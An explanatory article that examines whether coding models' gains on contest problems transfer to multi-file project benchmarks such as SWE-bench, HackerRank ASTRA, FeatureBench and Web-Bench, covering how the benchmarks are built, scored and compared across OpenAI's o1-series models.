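# Multi-file project benchmarks as a test of whether coding models' reasoning gains transfer beyond contest problems

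## Contest problems, project tasks and the question of transfer

A multi-file project benchmark is a set of programming tasks that require a language model to add or repair something in an existing codebase, such as a web application built with React, Django or Node.js. Researchers run these benchmarks alongside older tests that use puzzles from programming contests. AI systems now beat the best human contestants at those puzzles, but ordinary software work is rather different, so researchers compare the two scores to see how much of the progress carries over to such work.

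### Reasoning models and contest problems

Much of the progress on contests came with reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. During this training the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and attempts like the successful ones become more likely. When a program can check the answer, that check can provide the score. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describe it as the dominant method for checkable reasoning tasks. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI calls its own o1 the first large reasoning model and credits the training with helping o1 catch its mistakes, break a hard task into steps and try another approach when one fails.

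Such training needs tasks that are easy to score and hard enough that thinking helps, and contest problems meet both requirements. They are also self-contained. The problem statement includes everything the solver needs, and the solution usually fits in one file.

In an invented example of a contest problem, a courier firm has *n* deliveries, each with a start time and an end time. A van can make one delivery at a time and can begin the next as soon as the last one ends. The program must print the smallest number of vans that can cover all the deliveries. The problem statement specifies the input format, a maximum *n* of 200,000 and a time limit of two seconds. It also includes a sample in which the deliveries run from 1 to 4, from 2 to 6 and from 5 to 8, and the answer is 2.

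That sample is a public test, a test case the solver can see. The judge then runs the program on hidden tests, which only the grader has. One might contain 200,000 deliveries. A program that compares every pair would need some 20 billion comparisons and run out of time, while one that sorts the start and end times would finish easily. Another might contain many deliveries that end exactly when the next begins, to catch programs that use "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

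Good hidden tests take a lot of work to write. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeElo* that contest organisers often design them to catch particular wrong programs, and that most contest sites keep them secret. Researchers who copied problems from these sites therefore had to use weaker tests of their own. Programs that passed every test in one such collection, CodeContests, could still be wrong (about 4%) or too slow (about 42%). About 30% of problems also have more than one right output. If the courier problem asked which van should take which delivery, many answers would be right, and the organisers would have to write a small program, called a "special judge", to check each one. Quan and colleagues avoided both difficulties by submitting the models' programs to Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests, and recording the verdicts.

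Codeforces also produces the ratings that AI laboratories often report. If one contestant's rating is *d* points above another's, the predicted probability that the higher-rated one finishes ahead is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Mike Mirzayanov's *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015) gives this probability as about 0.75 for a gap of 200 points and about 0.9 for a gap of 400. After each contest, the site raises the ratings of people who placed better than predicted and lowers the ratings of those who placed worse.

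Quan and colleagues rated 33 models on contests from 2024, and the two highest-rated were reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 1578, above nearly 90% of human participants, and the open model QwQ-32B-Preview reached 1261, around the 60th percentile. The others ranked in the bottom quarter.

In July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Tokyo. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that two of the problems went unsolved by the 12 human finalists. The system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A month later, a system built on Nemotron, a family of open models, attempted the problems of the 2026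 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limits on time and submissions. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, against 498.27 for the top human, according to Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026).

Ginsburg also describes training a model specifically for contests. The team collected 22,000 contest problems and trained a small model on them, first by imitation of worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2025 olympiad rose from 130 points to 291. A procedure that generates, tests and refines many solutions to each problem raised it to 468, past the gold-medal threshold. A high contest score may therefore partly reflect practice on contest problems.

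### What a project task asks for

The algorithm problems at AtCoder's finals are known for requiring a lot of thinking but being relatively easy to implement, according to a post on X by the competitive programmer Psyho that The Decoder reported. Much everyday programming requires less thinking and more implementation work. In February 2025, OpenAI reported large gains on Codeforces and also tested its models on two sets of project tasks: HackerRank ASTRA, a collection of multi-file challenges, and SWE-bench Verified. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* states that the purpose was to learn whether reasoning helps only with algorithmic problems or also with the kind of practical work companies pay for.

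In a second invented example, an online shop runs on Django, a Python framework for web applications, and has 300 files of code. The solver receives this request: "Customers can still cancel an order after we've shipped it. Please stop this and tell them why." The solver has to find where the code records an order's status, where it handles a click on the cancel button, and where it draws the page that contains the button. Customers may also be able to cancel in a way the request doesn't mention, such as through the mobile app. The solver hasn't been told whether a half-shipped order counts as shipped, or what the message to the customer should be. The algorithm is only one comparison, but a solver could still easily get the task wrong.

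| | Contest problem | Project task |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver gets | A full statement with formats, limits and sample cases | A short request and a whole codebase |
| Files that change | Usually one new file | One or more existing files |
| Specification | Complete | Partial; the rest is in the code, in its conventions, or nowhere |
| What counts as correct | Right output on every hidden input, within the time and memory limits | The new behaviour works and the old behaviour survives |
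| Who wrote the tests | Contest organisers, to catch other people's wrong or slow programs | Often the project's own developers, to check their own change |

The last row matters more than it may seem to, because a project's test can reject a correct fix. A contest organiser writes tests for thousands of strangers and knows that every correct program must pass, but the developer who fixed the shop wrote a test with one particular fix in mind. If that test checks for the exact words of the developer's message, an equally good fix with different wording will fail.

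*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between self-contained code tasks and repository-level benchmarks. (A repository is a project's codebase and its change history.) Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues doubt that a strong score on one necessarily predicts a strong score on the other, because only the repository-level tasks require a solver to navigate a codebase, understand its dependencies and make targeted edits.

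### How SWE-bench turns an old bug into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the best-known repository-level benchmark, from the public records of GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. GitHub users can file an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer can answer with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers can merge.

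Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which suggests that the developer had written a test for the fix. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the fix, and discarded the candidate if no test went from failing to passing or if the software wouldn't install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

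Suppose the shop's code had been one of the 12 projects. The complaint about shipped orders would be the issue, and the developer's pull request would contain the fix and a new test that tries to cancel a shipped order. The test fails on the old code, which allows the cancellation, and passes once the fix blocks it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) labels this kind of test FAIL_TO_PASS. The shop's existing tests, such as one that checks that a customer can cancel an order that hasn't shipped, have the label PASS_TO_PASS because they pass before the fix and must still pass after it. They catch solutions that disable cancellation altogether.

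The model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It doesn't get the tests or the developer's change, which serves as the reference solution. The grader applies the model's edit, runs both groups of tests and counts the task as solved only if all of them pass.

Jimenez and colleagues give averages that show what "multi-file" means here. An issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 3,010 non-test files and about 438,000 lines, and the reference solution changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. So the solver reads across many files but typically edits very few, and a large part of the job is finding the right place to edit. Claude 2, the strongest model tested at the time, solved 1.96% of tasks when a keyword search chose which files it saw. It solved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the reference solution had edited, and 5.9% when the researchers also hid most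 of the irrelevant lines in those files. Finding the right place clearly mattered, but Claude 2 still failed more than 90% of tasks when this was done for it.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 together with the benchmark's creators. OpenAI had found that some of the original tasks were nearly impossible because the issue left out something the tests required or the tests rejected valid solutions. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious problem. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than fifteen minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. Scores on the subset became the standard figure in announcements of new models, and the best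 reached 80.9% before OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. OpenAI cited flawed tests and leaked solutions in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### Transfer as a causal claim

Scores on both contest problems and project tasks rose a great deal between 2023 and 2026. One possible explanation is that models learned to reason on problems that a program can check, and then reasoned better about everything, including software projects.

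Transfer here means an improvement on project tasks caused by reasoning ability that a model gained on other kinds of task, such as contest problems. The ideal test would compare a model *M* with a copy, *M*′, that differs only in having had extra training on contest problems. If *P* is the share of project tasks that a model solves, the effect of that training is *P*(*M*′) − *P*(*M*). A positive difference would still need careful interpretation, since contest practice might teach a model tidier Python as well as better reasoning. Commercial models don't come in such pairs. Laboratories change many things between releases, and several of those changes could raise both contest and project scores without any transfer.

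More data and computing power could also explain a newer model's higher project scores, since it has often been trained on more code of every kind and may be larger. Shibaev and colleagues define "general coding capability" as a hidden common factor that makes scores on diverse programming tasks rise and fall together. If a bigger training run raises that factor, contest and project scores both go up, and the contest training may have contributed nothing to the project scores.

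Laboratories can also train models directly on software tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model works step by step with files and commands. The trained model improved on all six software benchmarks in the study, including by 4.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro (a later benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench) and by 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Such gains don't require training on contest problems. A company that trains a model on both contest problems and repositories will see both scores rise, and an outsider can't tell from the scores alone whether the gains came from transfer.

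Higher scores on project tasks may also come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it files, tools and repeated attempts. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) credits progress on GitHub issues to both reasoning models and this agent software. OpenAI noted that replacing an early scaffold with a better one raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, from 2.7% to 28.3%. Scores can also rise through contamination, when a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in the training data, or through practice at the format the benchmark expects.

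There is some evidence that training on project tasks can also improve performance on short problems. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes models that did better on such problems after training on software-engineering tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model gained more than 29 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 small function-writing exercises. Scores on mathematics benchmarks also rose, although the added training contained no mathematics. But Shibaev and colleagues tested publicly released models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues, and found little or no gain on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest-style problems, or on other kinds of task within Django's own code. HumanEval is much easier than LiveCodeBench, which may explain part of the disagreement. In either case, a correlation between contest scores and project scores doesn't establish the direction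 of influence.

Hu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when studying a broader question, whether gains from reinforcement learning extend to subjects outside the training data. They first compared 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning, but many had trained on a mixture of subjects, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of any one subject. They then trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a different area: mathematics, code, or fields such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics improved results on code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved results on the less structured subjects. This experiment is close to the ideal test above. However, all seven of its coding benchmarks consist of short exercises or contest problems, so the result doesn't show whether the gains extend to project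 tasks. It also isn't clear whether a vague request about a shop's 300-file codebase belongs with the structured subjects or the unstructured ones.

Several kinds of study examine project tasks directly, and they can establish different things. Comparing a model with its reasoning successor from the same laboratory removes many differences in training recipe and so gives more direct evidence about reasoning, though only the laboratory knows what else it changed. Comparing models across laboratories can show whether those that lead on contests also lead on projects. A poor match would be evidence against strong transfer, while a close match could equally reflect general coding ability. Controlled experiments fit the definition of transfer most closely because the experimenter changes only the training data, but they usually use small models. Some experiments change only how long a finished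 model thinks, which isolates the use of reasoning but doesn't show where the model learned it. Error analyses can't measure the size of any transfer, but they can show whether the remaining failures are the kind that better reasoning would fix, such as a wrong algorithm, or the kind it might not, such as a wrong guess about whether a partly shipped order counts as shipped.

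## How a multi-file project benchmark is built

All of these studies need a set of project tasks, and whoever builds the set has to decide where the tasks come from, how much of the codebase the model sees, whether it can run its own code, and how to combine the results of many attempts into one score. Each decision affects what a higher score could mean. HackerRank, which sells programming tests to employers, made fairly simple choices for its ASTRA benchmark. It released ASTRA in January 2025, a month before OpenAI reported its own results on the benchmark.

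### What an ASTRA problem contains

ASTRA (Assessment of Software Tasks in Real-world Applications) consists of 65 problems from HackerRank's private library. The company originally wrote them to assess human developers. In *HackerRank-ASTRA* (2025), Xing, Bhatia and colleagues say they turned the problems into a benchmark after seeing even advanced models struggle with them.

Each problem comes with the files of a small, unfinished project, a request for a new feature and a set of tests. In one problem, the project is an online shop's product catalogue, which runs on Node.js and Express, a framework for handling web requests. The model has to write the code that adds, retrieves and updates product records. The request explicitly states that the shop may publish a product only if it is in stock and its price doesn't exceed the maximum retail price.

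On average, the request is 718 characters long, and the model receives 12 source and configuration files with 22,863 characters of code. The expected solution averages 84 lines, changes 2.3 files and is checked by 6.7 tests. *HackerRank Introduces New Benchmark to Assess Advanced AI Models*, a HackerRank press release in the National Law Review, gives 61 lines instead of 84. By either count, the model has to write much more code than for an average SWE-bench task, but it has far less to read.

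Xing and colleagues sort the problems into 10 main skill areas and 34 narrower ones. Form handling is the most common narrower skill, occurring 31 times, followed by connecting to other services (18) and keeping track of what a page should display (12). The frameworks include React, Angular, Node.js, Django, Spring Boot, Ruby on Rails and .NET. Several run on a server, but most problems concern the front end, the part of an application that runs in the user's browser. Some skills, such as Java, occur only once, so a model's score for Java depends on a single problem.

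HackerRank wrote ASTRA's tests for strangers, as the organizers of a programming contest do, so the tests should be less likely than SWE-bench's to require a detail that the request never mentioned. But real requests are often vague, and a good score on ASTRA doesn't show that a model can cope with that.

### From prompt to test results

For each problem, a script collects the project files and puts them into a prompt with the request and brief instructions. The prompt includes the source files the solution needs, so the model doesn't have to search for them as it would on SWE-bench.

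The model then sends a single reply that contains all the code it wants to add or change. Because a solution usually affects several files, the reply has to be in XML or JSON, two common formats for structured text, so that a script can tell where one file ends and the next begins. A model can write correct code and still break the format, for example by putting an ordinary line break where JSON requires a special code. Xing and colleagues wanted to measure programming rather than formatting, so another script repairs such errors before the tests begin. (The choice of format still affected most models' scores.)

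Next, the script inserts the new code into the project and starts the project in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the necessary software. It runs the tests there and records how many pass. The script does not give the model the tests or the results.

The whole procedure runs 32 times for each problem. Each run is a new conversation, so the model has no access to its earlier attempts. A full evaluation of one model therefore produces 65 × 32 = 2,080 solutions.

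All the models get the same files and one reply, so a better scaffold can't explain higher project scores. Similarly, OpenAI says in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that it couldn't use the hand-crafted tactics that had helped its models in contests, because ASTRA has no public tests. Any improvement has to come from the model, but the cause could still be more training on web code instead of better reasoning.

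### Three summaries of the same runs

Suppose a problem has *T* tests and the model attempts it *k* times. If run *j* passes *p*ⱼ tests, its score is *s*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ/*T*. Xing and colleagues calculate three figures from these scores:

- The mean score is *m* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ)/*k*. It gives credit for partial solutions.
- pass@1 is the number of runs with *s*ⱼ = 1, divided by *k*. It gives credit only when every test passes.
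- The standard deviation is √(((*s*₁ − *m*)² + (*s*₂ − *m*)² + … + (*s*ₖ − *m*)²)/*k*). It is zero if all the runs get the same score, and it grows as the scores spread out.

In ASTRA, *k* is 32. Its overall mean score and pass@1 are averages over the 65 problems. To measure consistency, Xing and colleagues use the median of the 65 problems' standard deviations, because a few very erratic problems could distort an average.

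The three figures can differ a lot. Suppose two models each attempt a problem with seven tests four times:

| Tests passed in each run | Mean score | pass@1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 0, 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5, 5, 6, 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.06 |

The first model's scores are 1, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.75. The second model passes 21 of 28 tests, which is also 0.75, but it never produces a complete solution. A developer who can check the result and ask again would probably prefer the first model, while one who plans to edit the code anyway might prefer the second, because its solutions always need about the same amount of repair.

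A model that fails every test every time would have a standard deviation of zero, so a low standard deviation isn't good in itself. The lowest median standard deviation in the first ASTRA results was 0.05. A problem with seven tests has about that value if four or five of its 32 runs fail the same test and the rest pass all seven.

The 32 runs make the result for each problem quite precise, but they can't make up for the small number of problems. If the 65 problems are a random sample of a larger class of similar work, a model that solves 60% of them every time and the rest never has a pass@1 with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/65), or about 6 percentage points. More runs wouldn't reduce this error. Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of the noise, but Xing and colleagues did so and still found that most differences between models weren't statistically significant. A benchmark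 of this size could easily miss a modest amount of transfer.

### What ASTRA leaves out

ASTRA focuses on the front end and covers only new features, so it can't show how well a model finds and fixes bugs. Both the input and the output are text, although front-end developers spend a lot of time looking at the page they are building. The model also has no tools and gets no feedback, which Xing and colleagues list among the benchmark's limitations. A model that mistypes a file name can therefore fail every test, whereas a developer would see an error message within seconds and correct the name.

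The input is also short by the standards of 2026. The request and source files total about 23,600 characters, or roughly 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process, at about four characters each). Every model in the original evaluation could accept at least 128,000 tokens. ASTRA therefore provides little evidence of whether a model can keep track of a large codebase.

Xing and colleagues have made "all 65 project questions" public, but their paper doesn't mention the tests. HackerRank lists a public dataset with 65 rows on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A model that trained on the tests could learn the exact results they check for. The problems alone could help a newer model if people have posted solutions to them. This is less of a problem for the original results, because those models came out before the dataset.

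### Larger tasks and longer chains

Writing a project by hand takes a lot of work, which limits how big the tasks can be. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead removes working features from 24 open-source Python packages and has models rebuild them. For each task, the researchers choose a test file for the feature they want to remove and several test files for other parts of the package. They run all the tests and record which functions call which. They must keep any function that the other tests use, but can remove the remaining functions that serve the chosen feature. They then check that the other tests still pass, that the feature's own tests now fail, and that putting the code back makes all the tests pass again. The only manual step is to specify how to install each package, which takes about three minutes.

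The deleted code serves as the reference solution. For tasks that extend an existing codebase, it averages 790 lines in 15.7 files, about nine times as many lines as in ASTRA. In a smaller group of tasks, the model has to build the feature with no surrounding code.

Zhou and colleagues' tests call functions by name, so a correct solution would fail if it used a different name. To prevent this, each request lists the names, locations, inputs and outputs of the functions the tests will call. This is one reason the average request has 4,818 words, about 25 times as many as a SWE-bench issue. When Zhou and colleagues left these details out of 30 tasks, the success rate fell from 10% to 3.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 20% to 16.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. They call this a "marked decline", but it amounts to two tasks for Gemini 3 Pro and one for GPT-5.1-Codex.

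FeatureBench provides better evidence that the size of the task matters. Eight of its 24 packages also appear in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from those packages, compared with 74.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench's contamination may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, since success on FeatureBench also fell as the amount of missing code rose.

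Large tasks also widen the gap between the mean score and pass@1. The same model passed 45.5% of the tests for new features across all 200 tasks, but it passed every test on only 10.5% of the tasks. A FeatureBench task has about 63 new-feature tests on average, so a solver can pass most of them and still receive no credit under pass@1.

Another way to make tasks longer is to have each one build on the last. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 web projects that experienced engineers designed, each with 20 tasks in a fixed order. The model's own code from one task becomes the starting point for the next. A finished project has about 1,950 lines in 23 files and would take a senior engineer four to eight hours. As in ASTRA, the model has no tools and replies with a set of files, but if its code fails, it gets the error messages and one more attempt. A second failure ends the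 project.

Web-Bench's version of pass@1 is the share of the 20 tasks that the model completes before its first failure, so it is much stricter than ASTRA's. A model that first fails at task 6 scores 25% even if it could have done all the later tasks. The best score in April 2025 was 25.1%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was low compared with scores on other benchmarks of the time, but a model with an 84% chance of success on each task would also score about 25%, because it would complete only about five tasks in a row on average. The actual success rate per task was probably somewhat lower than 84%, because Xu and colleagues reported the best of five samples.

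Web-Bench also allowed Anthropic's Claude models up to 50,000 tokens of input and the other models only 10,000, cutting off anything longer. At roughly ten tokens a line, a finished project needs about 20,000 tokens, so the other models could not have received a whole one. Most attempts ended while the project was still small, so the limit may not have mattered much, but it makes the Claude models' lead harder to interpret.

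### Building an application from nothing

All ASTRA and SWE-bench tasks, and most FeatureBench tasks, start from existing code. Tasks in two other benchmarks require several files that work together, but they aren't project tasks in the strict sense because they start from only a description.

*BaxBench* covers back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It combines 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, with 14 frameworks in six programming languages, making 392 tasks. Because each application appears in every framework, researchers can tell whether a model has trouble with the application's logic or with the framework. This helps them study transfer, since contest practice might improve a model's logic but would teach it almost nothing about Express or Rails. After testing each program, the grader also attacks it, and on average it broke into about half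 of the programs that had worked correctly. In the original results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 62%. The leaderboard in Wizwand's *Functional correctness for backend applications on Baxbench* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 69.8% in December 2025.

The other benchmark of this kind, *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can build a complete web application, such as a habit tracker or a tool for approving purchases, from a description in non-technical language. GPT-5 drafted the 100 descriptions, and product managers edited them. Of the 100 applications, 28 have to send email or take payments, and the model connects them to test versions of those services. The model can use a terminal and a browser for up to five hours. It has to use React and a few other specified tools, because the applications would otherwise vary too much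 to evaluate consistently. An AI agent then clicks through the finished application to see whether it works.

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score in the original paper, at 61.8%. By December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 83.5%, according to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). The two scores aren't directly comparable, because in November Vals AI began requiring every step of a test to work, when 90% had previously been enough to pass. But the stricter rule lowered the scores of the applications that Vals AI regraded, so lenient grading can't explain the improvement.

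| Benchmark | Size | Frameworks | What the model reads | Tools and feedback | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 65 problems | React, Angular, Node.js, Django and others | About 6,000 tokens | None | 63.9% (o1, 2025) |
| Web-Bench | 50 projects of 20 tasks | React, Vue, Angular, Next.js and others | Up to 10,000 tokens, or 50,000 for Claude | Error messages and one retry | 25.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, April 2025) |
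| BaxBench | 392 tasks | 14 back-end frameworks | A description of the application | None in the original set-up | 69.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025) |
| FeatureBench | 200 tasks | 24 Python packages | 2 to 8 million tokens per task | Terminal, file editing and internet | 12.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex, February 2026) |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 applications | React, Vite, Tailwind CSS, Supabase | A description of under a page; about 35 million tokens in total for the top model | Terminal, browser and web search for up to five hours | 83.5% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |

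The scores in the last column measure different things, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest. The best results for Web-Bench, BaxBench and FeatureBench also come from models that are several generations old, and current models would probably do much better. On a more recent set of 21 Ruby on Rails tasks, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model three times per task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, which leaves little room for the benchmark to show further gains.

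Some benchmark builders have responded with even longer tasks. According to *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026), SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and five of them require building a copy of a whole software product. An average attempt uses about 27 million tokens. Each task is worth five percentage points, so small differences between models' scores mean very little.

Once a model has tools, its score may also depend on the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues ran two models in two scaffolds each. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 10.5% of the tasks with OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and 11.0% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. Gemini 3 Pro solved 4.5% with OpenHands and 5.0% with Google's scaffold. Each difference is one task in 200, which is tiny compared with the jump a better scaffold once gave GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite. But scores this low leave little room for a difference, and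 the number of steps a scaffold allows can still matter. On 30 of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro passed 22.9% of the tests with a limit of 50 steps and 43.8% with a limit of 100. Raising the limit to 500 added little more. If the limit is too low, two models that need different numbers of steps could therefore change places on a leaderboard without either becoming better at programming.

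## One model family on both kinds of test

In February 2025, OpenAI published *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which reports both contest and project scores for GPT-4o, a language model without reasoning training, and three later reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and an early version of o3). The models are now obsolete, but the paper is still a useful starting point because it compares one laboratory's models on Codeforces, ASTRA and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI concluded that the benefits of reasoning extend beyond contests to real software engineering.

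### Three benchmarks side by side

To rate the models on Codeforces, OpenAI simulated 12 contests from the site's top division, all held after the models' training data ended. A model could submit ten programs for each problem, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of them passed all the hidden tests. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, so OpenAI credited o3 with the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. It then worked out where the model would have placed in each contest and found the rating that best fitted those placings.

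GPT-4o's rating was 808, in the 11th percentile of human contestants. The ratings were 1258 for o1-preview (62nd percentile), 1673 for o1 (89th), and 2724 for the early o3 (99.8th).

On ASTRA, pass@1 was 50.91% for GPT-4o, 60.89% for o1-preview and 63.92% for o1. OpenAI's text doesn't give a result for o3.

On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported a gain of 8.1 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, 8.6 from o1-preview to o1, and 22.8 from o1 to o3. The 8.6 may be an error, because *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) lists 41.3% for o1-preview and 48.9% for o1, a gain of 7.6 points. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* gives 71.7% for o3 and the same 22.8-point lead over o1, which also puts o1 at 48.9%.

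| Step | Codeforces rating | ASTRA pass@1 | ASTRA mean score | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +9.98 points | +6.03 points | +8.1 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +3.03 points | +0.25 points | +8.6 points (or 7.6) |
| o1 to early o3 | +1,051 | Not stated | Not stated | +22.8 points |

Rating points don't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate, but we can still compare the gains between models within each benchmark. On Codeforces, the gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview was almost the same size as the gain from o1-preview to o1. By the site's formula, o1-preview would finish ahead of GPT-4o about 93% of the time, and o1 ahead of o1-preview about 92% of the time.

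On ASTRA, the step to o1-preview raised pass@1 by the equivalent of six or seven problems out of 65, while the step to o1 raised it by about two. That second step raised the mean score only from 75.55% to 75.80%, which is roughly one more test passed per full run, out of about 435.

A model can raise its pass@1 without raising its mean score much if it finishes solutions that were already nearly right. If the only change from o1-preview to o1 were that an extra 3.03% of attempts became fully correct, those attempts must already have passed about 92% of their tests for the mean score to rise by only 0.25 points. But a typical ASTRA problem has seven tests, so an attempt that fails just one passes 86%. So o1 probably did worse on some other attempts. Xing and colleagues found that it scored below both o1-preview and GPT-4o on AngularJS, Java Spring Boot, Java and Selenium (a tool for testing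 web pages), though Java and Selenium each occur only once.

The same calculation gives about 40% for the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Many of those attempts must have gone from largely broken to fully working, which is a more impressive improvement.

SWE-bench Verified shows no slowdown like the one on ASTRA. If the gain from o1-preview to o1 is taken as 7.6 percentage points, the score rises by 1.8, 1.8 and 2.2 percentage points per 100 rating points over the three steps between models. This steady rate is what one would expect if reasoning ability drove both scores.

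However, the steadiness depends on the choice of ratings. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, lists GPT-4o at 900, o1-preview at 1250 and o1 at 1841, according to the programmer Simon Willison. With those ratings and Neowin's reported 2727 for o3, the three figures become 2.3, 1.3 and 2.6. The mismatch on ASTRA also gets worse, because the rating now rises much more from o1-preview to o1 than from GPT-4o to o1-preview. OpenAI released more than one version of o1 in December 2024, so part of the problem may be that "o1" doesn't refer to exactly the same model in every evaluation.

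### HackerRank's five models

Xing and colleagues' own evaluation of ASTRA includes two models from other companies:

| Model | Mean score | pass@1 | Median standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 75.80% | 63.92% | 0.11 |
| o1-preview | 75.55% | 60.89% | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.07% | 62.74% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.17% | 58.15% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 69.52% | 50.91% or 58.15% | 0.20 |

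Xing and colleagues list two pass@1 scores for GPT-4o, 58.15% in their main table and 50.91% in a table that compares output formats. The lower score is almost certainly right. The higher one is identical to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score in the row above, and the two tables agree on pass@1 for every other model they share. OpenAI's stated gain of 9.98 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview also fits only the lower score, since the higher one would reduce the gain to 2.74 points.

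Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, yet it beat o1-preview on ASTRA's pass@1 and came within 1.2 points of o1, which counts against the view that reasoning training is what raises project scores. Its scores also varied the least from run to run, by a statistically significant margin. A model of the kind that Quan and colleagues had placed in the bottom quarter of contestants could therefore match o1 on ASTRA, presumably because its developer had improved it in some way other than reasoning training. But this doesn't tell us how o1-preview came to beat GPT-4o, because two models can reach the same score in different ways.

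The reasoning models don't consistently lead when results are broken down by skill either. o1 led on form handling, the most common skill, and on pagination (splitting results across pages). Claude led on managing what a page displays, filtering data and working with databases, while GPT-4o led on routing, which connects web addresses to the right code. Claude also led on sorting, perhaps the skill closest to a contest problem, but sorting occurs only three times.

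Xing and colleagues tested the differences in mean score with paired t-tests. For two models, the test takes the difference between their scores on each of the 65 problems and calculates

*t* = *d* / (*s*/√65),

where *d* is the average difference and *s* is the standard deviation of the 65 differences. A *t* above about 2, or below about −2, is significant at the usual 5% level. The only significant differences involved GPT-4o, and the results for pass@1 were similar. HackerRank's press release in the National Law Review nevertheless called o1 the top performer.

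ASTRA provides little evidence about the step from o1-preview to o1. By the formula, a 0.25-point difference would be significant only if *s* were about one point or less, which is unlikely because o1 would need almost exactly the same tiny advantage on every problem. For pass@1, if *s* were 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for o1's gain would run from about −2 to 8 points, which includes a small decline as well as a gain almost as large as the previous one. The slowdown on ASTRA may therefore be partly noise, and it is not proof that contest gains had stopped transferring.

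The reply format also had a surprisingly large effect. o1-preview's pass@1 was 60.89% with XML but 54.75% with JSON, a difference twice as large as the gap between o1-preview and o1. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 50.91% to 50.31%, so o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o was 9.98 points with XML but only 4.44 with JSON.

This is partly because o1-preview made JSON formatting errors in an average of 2.3% of cases, even with detailed instructions. An evaluation that used only JSON would have shown less than half the benefit from reasoning on the same programming problems.

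### What else changed between the models

OpenAI has not disclosed what tasks it used to train these models. It added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought between GPT-4o and o1-preview, but it may also have changed the rest of the training data. The reinforcement learning may have included project tasks, in which case some of the gains on ASTRA and SWE-bench came from direct practice.

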